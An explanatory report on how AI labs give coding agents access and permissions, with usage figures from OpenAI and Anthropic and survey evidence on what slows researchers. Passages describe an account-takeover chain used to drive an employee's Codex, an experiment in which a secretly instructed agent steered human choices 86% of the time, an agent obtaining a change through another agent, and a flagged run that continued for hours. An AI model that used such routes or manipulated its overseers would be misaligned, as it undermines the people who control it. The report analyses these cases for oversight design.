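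Automated tests and rules give the agent much of the feedback a human reviewer would. The team divides the code into layers and lets each layer depend only on certain others. Custom checks enforce this, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent gets advice as soon as it makes a mistake. Tests can also keep an agent working for a long time. In the talk that OpenAI summarized, an engineer described a run in which Codex worked for seven hours, through more than 200 rounds of testing, to produce a change of about 500 lines. The run would have taken days if a person had needed to check each round.

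In five months, the team merged about 1,500 pull requests, and Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken ten times as long. Agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, so for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences into the repository as rules and set other agents to look for violations. A person can usually review each violation in under a minute.

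Lopopolo's engineers started with an empty repository, so their experience is a poor guide to how long an established lab would need. A research monorepo contains years of code that people wrote for each other, and hundreds of people may be using it while someone reorganizes it. Research code is also harder to test, since an error in a data loader may make a model only slightly worse. A lab therefore has more reason to keep a human reviewer for this kind of code, even after it has rebuilt everything around the agent.

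n code like this, a lab has more reason to keep a human reviewer even after it has rebuilt everything around the agent.

### What one large repository can cost

A monorepo suits agents because they can search all of a company's code at once. An agent that changes the data loader in the earlier example can find every training run and evaluation that uses it. If the lab had split its code into twenty repositories and given the agent access to three of them, the agent could easily break code in a fourth that it didn't know existed.

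The same breadth of access helps an intruder. On July 25, 2026, a team from the security startup Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal monorepo. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that the team combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with one in the company's sign-in system to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through one of these accounts, they could use an employee's Codex, which was connected to OpenAI's code. They had it open a harmless pull request as proof, then stopped. This took less than 72 hours from their first discovery. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their report and later paid them $6,500.

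The team avoided learning anything sensitive, so the case shows only what an attacker could have reached. Employees can also connect Slack and email to ChatGPT, so an attacker might have reached those through a single account too. An attacker with an agent would not need to know the codebase, since the agent could find the valuable parts.

In *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, Plumb (2026) separates permission to read code from permission to change it. GitHub, which hosts OpenAI's repository, can require reviews and tests before anyone merges a change. But its read permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company can't use them to limit an agent to certain folders of a monorepo. A strict merge rule would have kept Hacktron's pull request out of the product, but it would not have stopped a thief from reading the code. Stolen code may harm an AI lab more than an unwanted change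 would, because the lab's training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

Giving Codex a narrower account of its own would have limited what the intruders could reach through it, but it would also have made Codex less useful to that employee every day. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, suggests short-lived credentials for agents and separate repositories for code that needs different levels of protection. Short-lived credentials barely hinder an agent if it can renew them during a long run. Separate repositories are a harder choice for a lab, because its research agents probably most need to read the code it would most want to restrict.

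### Measuring what agents may do without asking

Outsiders know very little about how much access each lab gives its agents. The permission lists that Chan and colleagues proposed would show which actions need human review. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report quantities too, above all how much computing power agents can use for experiments without a person's approval. They also want reports on agents' access to training runs and to evaluation suites, the collections of tests a lab uses to judge its models. They draw here on an October 2026 paper from the research organization RAND, which they say treats an agent's autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs.

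They single out computing power because it limits what an agent can do with its own ideas. In an interview they cite, the AI researcher Noam Brown guessed that a lab with all the most brilliant people in the world but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than labs make today. With a large compute budget, an agent could train a model that nobody had requested.

A compute limit for each agent would not be enough, since agents can work together. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If each could use ten chip-hours a day without asking, together they could use 300,000, equivalent to running 12,500 chips around the clock. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the measure to cover groups of agents that can coordinate. Clinton's incident agent got its code change by asking another agent, which suggests that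 the same should apply to permissions other than compute.

Companies would also have to agree on what counts as approval. If a reviewing model approves a job, no person has authorized it, so the chips it uses should count toward the agents' own budget. A lab that counted the model's decision as approval could report an agent budget of almost zero while its agents ran thousands of experiments.

Google DeepMind's agents already control part of its computing budget, so it could in principle publish such a figure now. The figure would be useful for more than safety, because a lab could raise its agents' budget without changing the model and see whether the old budget had been a barrier.

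### Decisions that people still make

The *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026, reports that in some projects AI systems now propose and test their own ideas, but that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. Senior staff make the decisions that are costly or hard to reverse. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these decision-makers include chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers responsible for a company's scaling policy, which sets its rules for developing more dangerous models.

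Much less is known about which of these decisions labs intend to keep for people as agents improve. Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 filing that it was considering a requirement for human review and approval of certain decisions, but it did not name them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest what a list might include:

- starting an expensive pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, or scaling up an experiment
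- releasing a model, or putting it to work inside the company
- weakening the monitoring of agents
- pausing development, or shutting down agents or training runs

Keeping people in charge of shutdowns carries a particular risk, because waiting for a person to act can prolong the harm. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A lab could let a monitor pause a run immediately and have a person decide whether to resume it. This would waste some chip time whenever the monitor was wrong.

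Keeping a decision on the list also does not guarantee that a person really makes it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favor one option, and chose that option 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. The proposed remedy is to mix deliberately flawed proposals with the real ones and count how many the responsible person rejects. This test would be simple to run for small experiments, since a manager may approve dozens of them. It would take a long time to produce useful results for a decision that a lab makes only a few times a year, such as starting the next large training run.

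## What usage records show about the speed of adoption

Labs publish little about what their agents are allowed to do, but OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures on how much their staff use them. Use can rise because a lab removed a barrier or because its model improved, and the two often happen within a few weeks of each other. The figures are still the best evidence of how quickly agents spread, as long as readers know what each one measures.

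### OpenAI's figures

At the start of 2026, the typical researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's September report, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculates these figures by valuing the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) at the price outside customers would pay, which is probably well above what the company spends to run the model. It counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

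OpenAI published new figures in November. The figures in the table come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), except the one for heavy users, which comes from Udinmwen and may refer to a different 90th percentile.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median use per researcher per day | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Heavy users, per day | over $7,000 (mid-August) | up to $23,000 (November report) |
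| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day (November report) |
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

Median use quadrupled in about two months. Emberson's Epoch AI analysis, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fits growth curves whose rate can change at some date and finds a similar pace. If the doubling continued, the median researcher would be using more than $150,000 a day by April 2027, so growth will have to slow soon, if only for lack of chips. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how a lab's research spending is split between capital, such as computing, and people. Use of $2,400 a day over 230 working days would total about $550,000 a year, comparable to many researchers'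 pay, though the real cost to OpenAI is probably much lower.

Agent-workdays are easy to misread because they measure running time, not output. One agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, and OpenAI counts all agents, including subagents that other agents start. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day. A researcher who leaves three agents running for eight hours has used three agent-workdays, even if two of them spent the whole time on the same bug.

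Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. Running time then rose from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August to an average of 5.7 per day in November. That is growth of between 1.8 and 2.6 times, depending on whether the November average includes weekends. If it does, 5.7 a day is about 40 agent-workdays a week, or 8 for each of the five human workdays. Median spending grew fourfold over the same period. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median. Agents may also be using more tokens per hour or running on a more expensive model.

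OpenAI calculates the success rates using an AI classifier that judges sessions and estimates how long the work would have taken a person. The November rates count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The September report also counted successes that needed at least one intervention, which made up more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks over the previous six months. If that was still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that agents succeeded at over 70% of these tasks with or without help. This is only a rough estimate because the two reports may define an intervention differently.

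The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so the improvement could come from stronger models or from researchers choosing better what to delegate. Udinmwen's figures suggest how much the choice of tasks could matter, since 79% of training-run checks passed but only 25% of complex inference coding did. If researchers had delegated only inference coding in March and switched 39% of their requests to training-run checks by October, the success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% with no change in the model. That is nearly the whole reported rise for 2–4 hour tasks. The real shift was surely smaller, since researchers delegated many kinds of work in March too. They also began to delegate harder and longer tasks, which lowers any given model's overall success rate.

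OpenAI sorted agents' tokens by the six phases in Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, research and infrastructure code took the largest share. By August, every kind of activity had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share.

Token counts are a poor measure of planning, though. An experiment can take thousands of lines of code, while a decision to stop it takes one sentence, so planning would use few tokens even if agents made all the decisions. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence of who does the planning.

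### Anthropic's figures

Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company's staff merged. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, about fifteen months later, Claude wrote more than 80%. A headline in The Decoder put the share at over 90%, but Anthropic's own text gives the lower figure.

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents passed its employees in total hours worked. By August, agents worked six hours for every human hour, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce. The March total includes agents that run by themselves, while the August ratio covers only the interactive agents that employees direct, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese report on the study.

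The August ratio for all agents must have been higher, perhaps much higher. If Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents ran around the clock in August, they worked 720,000 hours a day. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the company's headcount at more than 3,500. At eight hours each, those employees would work about 28,000 hours a day. The ratio would then be about 26 to 1, and most agent hours would come from agents that no employee was directing at the time.

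Agents at OpenAI began working more hours than humans in about June, roughly three months after agents at Anthropic did. The gap may reflect little difference in the speed of adoption, because OpenAI's figure covers only its research organization, while Anthropic's covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff.

Anthropic also reports that 76% of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks succeeded in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and counted one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The 76% rate is about twice OpenAI's for 4–8 hour tasks, but this is weak evidence about whose agents are better, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long they take.

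### What counts as work led by AI

Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research and development AI performs, how well they oversee their agents' actions, and how they allocate computing power. The first measure uses automation levels from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy).

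Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. This seems to match level 4 in Epoch AI's version of the scale. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time. If Claude leads ten one-hour checks and a person leads one thirty-hour design, Claude has led ten of the eleven tasks but only a quarter of the work. The weighting keeps many small chores from dominating the result.

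Claude also supplied some of the ratings, and a model may overrate its own work. Missing information could be a larger problem, because people settle many questions in meetings and direct messages that nobody logs. Session records might show Claude carrying out an idea but not the conversation in which two researchers came up with it, so a rater working from those records would give Claude too much credit. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one, and they could check a sample of ratings by asking the people involved.

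The steep rise may also exaggerate how much the work changed. A task counts as led by Claude once Claude does most of it, so a modest improvement can push many tasks past that threshold at once. If Claude had done 45% of every task in February and 55% in August, the index would have gone from 0 to 100%. The average level across all tasks would show the change better.

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google and Anthropic measure different things, so this figure doesn't necessarily put Google far behind. If an agent writes most of a change and a person redirects it once, the agent could count as leading at Anthropic, while the change could count as needing a person at Google. The remaining 12% at Google is a stricter measure, closer to AL5 than to AL4.

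None of these measures shows why a person was involved. A Google engineer may have stepped in because the agent was going wrong, because it couldn't open a file, or because a rule required it. If raters recorded the reason along with the level, the same exercise would show how much of the remaining human work comes from barriers.

### Agents waiting for people

Anthropic's agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person, which is the most direct sign of a barrier in these records. If that waiting time stayed the same, even an infinitely fast agent would shorten a session by only 20%.

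Some of the idle time costs the company very little, because a waiting agent uses hardly any chip time. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes, and its user then needs ten minutes to read what it did and decide what comes next. Two agents are enough to keep the user always busy, completing one round every ten minutes. With five agents, the user still completes one round every ten minutes, but each agent works for only ten minutes out of every fifty. The agents are idle 80% of the time, and three of the five add nothing.

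Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the company's study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the example, the ten minutes of attention each round needs limit the user's output. Cutting that to five minutes would double the output, while making the agents twice as fast would not help this user.

It would help to know what people spend this attention on. Permission prompts probably account for little of it, at least by August, when auto mode had become the default for staff. That leaves reading results, answering questions, correcting mistakes and thinking of the next task. The 80% includes both agents waiting for a user to approve a finished change, which is a barrier, and agents waiting to be corrected because they misunderstood the task, which is an ability limit.

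Anthropic's usage data from 2025 suggest that agents had already begun to interrupt people less often. Over six months, the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20. People seem to have used the attention this freed to run more agents, which left agents waiting for input again.

Managing the agents has become work. The share of interactive Claude sessions that employees devote to it, for example by building tools to monitor other agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of that increase comes from the company's growth, but even technical staff who manage nobody spend 16% more time in meetings.

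A model can save people's attention by doing some of the reading. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had got past whatever checks people were doing at the time.

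OpenAI's records include a case where researchers' wait for help from other people did get shorter. Researchers post questions in an internal channel when they need technical support from another team, and the number of posts per day has fallen, as has attendance at the office hours. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Meanwhile, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, so requests per experiment must have fallen even faster.

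This is good but not conclusive evidence that agents removed a delay, because better infrastructure would also produce fewer questions, and some researchers may now ask a colleague privately. If agents did cause the drop in questions, they needed both the skill to diagnose a failed job and permission to read its logs. The change also spread without anyone needing to redesign the support system, because each researcher could ask an agent first. Human review is harder to drop this way, since one researcher usually can't decide alone to skip it.

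### Better models or fewer barriers?

Removing a barrier between model releases should increase use while the model stays the same, and a better model should increase use as soon as staff get it, even if permissions don't change. In practice, the two changes happen too close together to separate their effects cleanly.

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions into an editor. The increase may reflect the removal of this tool barrier, but the models were also improving. In March 2024, according to Anthropic, its best model could complete software tasks that take people four minutes. That rose to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. Letting the 2024 model run code would have helped much less, because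 it would have made more mistakes than it fixed on any long task.

One incident shows how access and capability combine. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs and took about two hours to find the debugging flag that caused the crashes, work that would normally take a person two to three days. Without access to the cluster, Claude could only have suggested settings for the engineer to try. A weaker model with the same access might have taken longer than the engineer or made the crash worse.

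Wilmers and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison by following individual employees over time. They find that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring more productive people therefore can't explain the rise, which matters at a company that tripled in size within a year. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of better access, because a new tool often brings both. People may also adopt a tool just when they have a project that suits it.

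Spending at OpenAI seems to have jumped in late July, possibly because researchers had just gained internal access to a new model. That model was probably Astra, since OpenAI was already running experiments on it that month. Falling barriers are a less likely cause, because OpenAI was tightening restrictions on its research environments at the time. But those restrictions applied to training runs, so staff may have kept using coding agents much as before.

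A new model could also raise spending without increasing the use of agents. If it costs twice as much per token, spending doubles when researchers switch to it and do the same work. Daily running time would help to distinguish higher prices from greater use, because a price increase leaves it unchanged. A single release also cannot easily explain why median spending kept doubling about every month until October. Either more improvements followed, or researchers needed weeks to learn what the new model could do.

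Even if the suggestion is right, barriers can still matter, because a lab decides when its staff may use a model. If a model was good enough in June but researchers didn't get it until late July, the company's decision limited use during those weeks.

Both labs introduced automatic approvals in the spring, and the timing roughly matches the rise in agents' hours. OpenAI's staff had mostly switched to automatic approvals by the end of April, a month or two before agents' running time passed that of people. Anthropic's auto mode arrived in the same month that agents' hours passed employees' hours. The change probably caused some of the increase, because agents that don't stop for approval can run longer and in larger numbers. Auto mode can't account for all of Anthropic's growth, however, because the total was already rising before it arrived.

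Differences between colleagues suggest that models and company rules don't fully explain adoption. In August, a researcher at OpenAI's 90th percentile had almost twelve times the usage of the median researcher, though most researchers there presumably had the same models and similar permissions. Some work suits agents better, and a few people may run large automated jobs, but habit and attention probably matter too. Removing a company-wide barrier does little for a researcher who has not yet found a good way to use what is already allowed.

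The dates suggest that labs adopt useful agents within months, and that much of the timing probably depends on when better models become available. The labs could clarify this by publishing daily use figures alongside the dates when staff received each new model and permission. They must already have this information, and it would reveal less about their research than many figures they have published.

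### Why more activity may not mean more progress

Running time can fall as agents become more efficient. If a new model finishes in one hour what used to take three, running time falls by two-thirds, and the lab gets the same work sooner. Running time can also rise without more work getting done, as when an agent gets stuck and tries the same fix all night. The total also depends on whether it includes time an agent spends waiting for a person. If Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to one human hour included all the idle time in sessions, agents would have been active for only 1.2 hours per human hour.

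Spending and token counts have similar problems as measures of adoption. An agent that rereads the same large file uses more tokens than one that reads it once. And because researchers do not pay for their own use, they have little reason to stop an agent whose work is only slightly useful.

Line counts are hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If Claude wrote 90% of that code, the other 10% would equal 0.8 times what an engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code. For engineers to be writing only a tenth of what they used to, Claude's share would have to be almost 99%. Unless the share is that high, most of Claude's code has added to what people write rather than replacing it.

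A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. One reader questioned this because the 90% figure counts only code that people commit to the relevant repositories. Committed code has passed some judgment, but it can still be work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Probably no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were useful but worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

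The number of experiments is a better measure of research than the number of lines of code. But OpenAI acknowledges that its record in August partly reflects more computing power. Researchers also have less reason to drop unpromising experiments when experiments are easier to launch, so a team that runs three times as many may learn much less than three times as much.

OpenAI sorts its November measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code, experiments and an index of how capable its models are. Of these three outputs, only the index measures what the research is meant to produce. METR (2026) explains that it is hard to tell from such an index how much of a gain came from AI's research, because one also has to estimate what human researchers and extra training compute contributed. The gain also appears only after the lab has trained the improved model, so removing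 a barrier today might not affect the index for months.

Outsiders also depend on what labs choose to publish, which Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures that rose steeply. A lab where use had stalled because of strict security rules would have less reason to publish, so the public figures probably make adoption look faster than it is across all labs.

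## What lab researchers say slows them down

Usage records show how long agents run, but rarely why a person had to step in. People who work with agents can often explain why, and several groups have asked them since 2024. Their answers are good evidence of which obstacles people notice, but much weaker evidence of how much each one slows work down.

### What researchers expected in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each about their daily work and what AI might take over within five years. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. All eight expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or interpret results. Two thought that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Another called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely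 optimistic upper bound.

Some of the obstacles they named would remain even if the models were good enough. Two participants doubted that researchers could hand over implementation, because researchers come to understand an experiment by writing its code. Someone who writes it by hand makes dozens of small decisions and can recall them when a result looks odd. This is a workflow barrier as long as a person has to interpret the result. If an agent could interpret it equally well, nobody would need to remember those decisions, so the barrier exists partly because agents can't yet interpret results as well as researchers can.

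Three participants worried that agents might need a lot of computing power, and thought labs might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models. Four raised concerns about reliability. An agent saves very little time if a person has to check everything it produces and checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

The researchers worried less about connecting agents to a lab's code. Those who mentioned this problem thought developers would probably solve it. Clusters were a harder case. One participant kept a spreadsheet of training jobs by hand and consulted the scheduler's documentation to submit them. Another spent much of their time on faults in large clusters. Research papers don't usually describe these faults, so a model would have had little chance to learn about them from its training data.

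### Missing context and cleanup in 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and interviewed 53 of them. Its best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, while others took it to mean that the work needed only a light check.

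One engineer described a "cold start problem" as "probably the biggest blocker right now". The engineer knew a great deal about the team's code that Claude did not, and doing the task was quicker than explaining all of it. This is a barrier because the same model would do better if it had that knowledge. It persists because no single task justifies the effort of removing it. If an explanation takes 30 minutes to write and saves ten minutes per task, it takes three tasks to recover the time, so an engineer who expects to do only one will skip it. A team that shares its notes recovers the time much sooner.

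Some respondents spent more time on some types of task when they used Claude. They had to debug and clean up its code, which points to a limit in Claude's ability, and they had to understand code they had not written, which takes time even when the code is correct. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Several people worried that delegating so much would weaken the skills they needed to check Claude's work. If they are right, review could become slower as agents take over more of the coding, even if the code improves.

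Staff also kept for themselves design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organization. Interviews can't show whether agents lack taste or only that knowledge. To find out, a lab would have to give an agent the organizational knowledge and see whether its designs were still poor.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had done so before. The questions were mostly about the future. Many participants described an early stage in which AI speeds up research but still depends on human oversight, which limits the pace. One professor expected that people would later become the bottleneck and that companies would then try to remove them "by all means". The sample probably leans toward people with strong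 views on the subject, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part.

Limited computing power came up in ten of the 25 interviews, usually as a reason for labs to keep their best models to themselves. A chip that serves customers cannot run experiments at the same time. A former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is even roughly right, a lab that is short of chips for its agents could reassign some that now serve customers, so part of the shortage is a business decision. Pressure in the opposite direction also came up in ten interviews, because labs sell access to their models for the revenue they need to satisfy investors.

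### Complaints about judgment in 2026

Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. That estimate is disputed, and it doesn't show what was still slowing them down.

Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November 2026 report criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", a common term for plentiful, low-quality output, according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

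Agents' poor judgment seems to reflect limited ability, but some of it may come from missing information, such as a failed attempt that nobody wrote down. Slop is also partly an information problem, since Lopopolo's team got cleaner code from its agents after writing its preferences into the repository.

### Which complaints faded

The table sorts the complaints into barriers and ability limits.

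| Complaint | Kind | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are hard to connect to the lab's code | Barrier | Researchers expected a solution | Mostly gone |
| Agents lack the team's unwritten knowledge | Barrier | A main reason not to delegate | Smaller where teams write it down |
| Agents use too much computing power | Barrier | A worry for three of Owen's eight | Labs pay for it |
| Experiments wait for chips | Barrier | Common | Remains |
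| Checking agents' work takes too long | Both | A worry for four of Owen's eight | Probably larger |
| Agents write bad code | Mostly ability limit | Cleanup cost some people time | Remains |
| Agents analyze results badly or choose poor experiments | Mostly ability limit | Owen's eight expected this to last | Remains, with some exceptions |

Complaints about connecting agents to code and running them on clusters faded fastest. Labs gave agents the tools, and models became better at diagnosing faults, including the cluster problems that one of Owen's participants thought were too poorly documented for models to learn. The computing power agents need did not stop labs from using them. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, so the company evidently thinks running them is a better use of some chips than running more experiments.

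Researchers have also stopped writing most of their code by hand, despite the worry that they would no longer understand their experiments. The worry could still be justified, since a researcher who understands an experiment less well may misread its result without noticing, and none of these surveys would detect such mistakes.

Waiting for chips is a barrier by the usual test, but a lab can't remove it just by changing a rule. Experiment time was already the main constraint for most of Forethought's interviewees in 2024, and faster coding has probably made it more important. The LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had almost leveled off by November, although researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July. A shortage of chips would explain this, but so would a shortage of ideas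 worth testing or a shift toward fewer, larger experiments.

Complaints about review are the hardest to classify because the delay can come from a rule or from the agent's mistakes. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If engineers approve such repairs unchanged 99 times out of 100, the approval rule causes most of the waiting. If they reject one in five, most of it is due to the agent's mistakes, and dropping the rule would mean someone has to fix the pipeline later. A lab could find out which cause is larger by counting rejections for each type of change, but researchers' complaints don't include those counts.

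More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average, so there is also more to review. The company's mathematical work illustrates the burden. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Many of the results came with formal versions that a computer can check. Most AI research has nothing comparable, so a similar error in the analysis of a training run could go unnoticed for much longer.

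Researchers rarely mention missing permissions in the complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, possibly because many agents work with a researcher's own permissions. This is only weak evidence that permissions no longer matter, because the interviewers asked mainly about productivity, delegation and the future. Researchers may also not recognize the problem when it occurs. If an agent gives a poor answer because it couldn't open another team's logs, the researcher may never learn why, and the answer would look like bad analysis.

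Progress has sped up despite the obstacles researchers still report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November report on Anthropic as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. An obstacle can waste many hours of a researcher's week without contradicting that finding, as long as the rest of the work gets faster.

### Companies that do not own the model

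Companies outside the labs face several of the same obstacles, and comparing the two groups helps show which obstacles come from depending on someone else's model. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Seven of the companies used AI only as an assistant in their regular work. Four gave agents limited tasks such as code review or log analysis, and one had several agents working together. Four of the 12 had experimental agents that could do more than the AI in regular use there.

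Some of these companies couldn't send code or documents to an outside provider because of confidentiality, so they had to run smaller models on their own machines, which were less capable than the large cloud models. A lab largely avoids this trade-off because the strongest model available to it is its own and runs on machines it controls. But a lab may still keep some code secret from most of its staff, and an agent working for those staff can't read that code either.

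A lab also controls how long it keeps a model. One company needed old versions to reproduce earlier results, and had to worry whether a vendor would keep them available. The company also used its own programming languages and hardware, which general models handled poorly, and found it expensive to adapt a local model to them. A lab has the staff and chips to train a model on its internal code. But if it later sold access to that model, customers might be able to extract some of the code, so the lab would probably need a separate version for internal use.

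Safety regulation is another difference between these companies and AI labs. One company built a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, estimated their severity and drafted safety requirements. It could not use them for safety-related work because that work required documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the agents could answer the same question differently each time. Another safety rule at one company required two people to evaluate each code review. An AI lab can usually change how it reviews research code without asking a regulator.

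Labs also face the other two problems, missing context and the effort of checking. A practitioner called it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information", which is similar to what Anthropic's engineer said about the cold start. Two participants at companies that used AI only as an assistant said that, for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking and debugging generated code line by line. Tests could catch some errors but could not establish that the code did what its author intended, and a lab that owns its model has the same problem.

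Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited their small sample through professional networks, which favored people who already knew a lot about AI. The sample can show that an obstacle exists but not how common it is. Still, the comparison suggests that labs could adopt agents faster than most companies because they avoid some of the most rigid restrictions and because teams can gradually reduce the obstacles that labs share with other companies.

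### Why estimates of speed mislead

People are better at noticing an obstacle than at estimating how much faster AI makes them. In its 2025 study, Anthropic reported an average productivity gain of 50% but warned readers to treat it cautiously. The answers were not anonymous, so staff may have overstated the benefits of their employer's product. They also had to remember how they worked a year earlier. About half the respondents volunteered after seeing a Slack post, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to volunteer. Anthropic also cited a METR study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, overestimated how much AI had helped them.

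Seven months later the median estimate was about fourfold. Better models surely explain some of the increase, but a question about output also tends to get higher answers than one about productivity, because output includes work of little value.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, also contained a fourfold productivity figure, probably from the same survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic did not explain what it meant by productivity, what it had asked, or how far it believed the answer. The post guesses that the figure is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It defines the figure strictly, as how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to be equally productive without AI.

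An engineer could truthfully report a fourfold gain in output for a week in which they were only twice as productive. Suppose that with agents they finish work in 40 hours that would take 160 hours by hand. Suppose also that 100 of those 160 hours are for dashboards and small fixes that nobody would have made by hand, and that an hour of such work is worth a fifth as much as an hour of the rest. The week's output is then worth 60 + 20 = 80 hours, twice the 40 hours worked. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work they would not have done without it.

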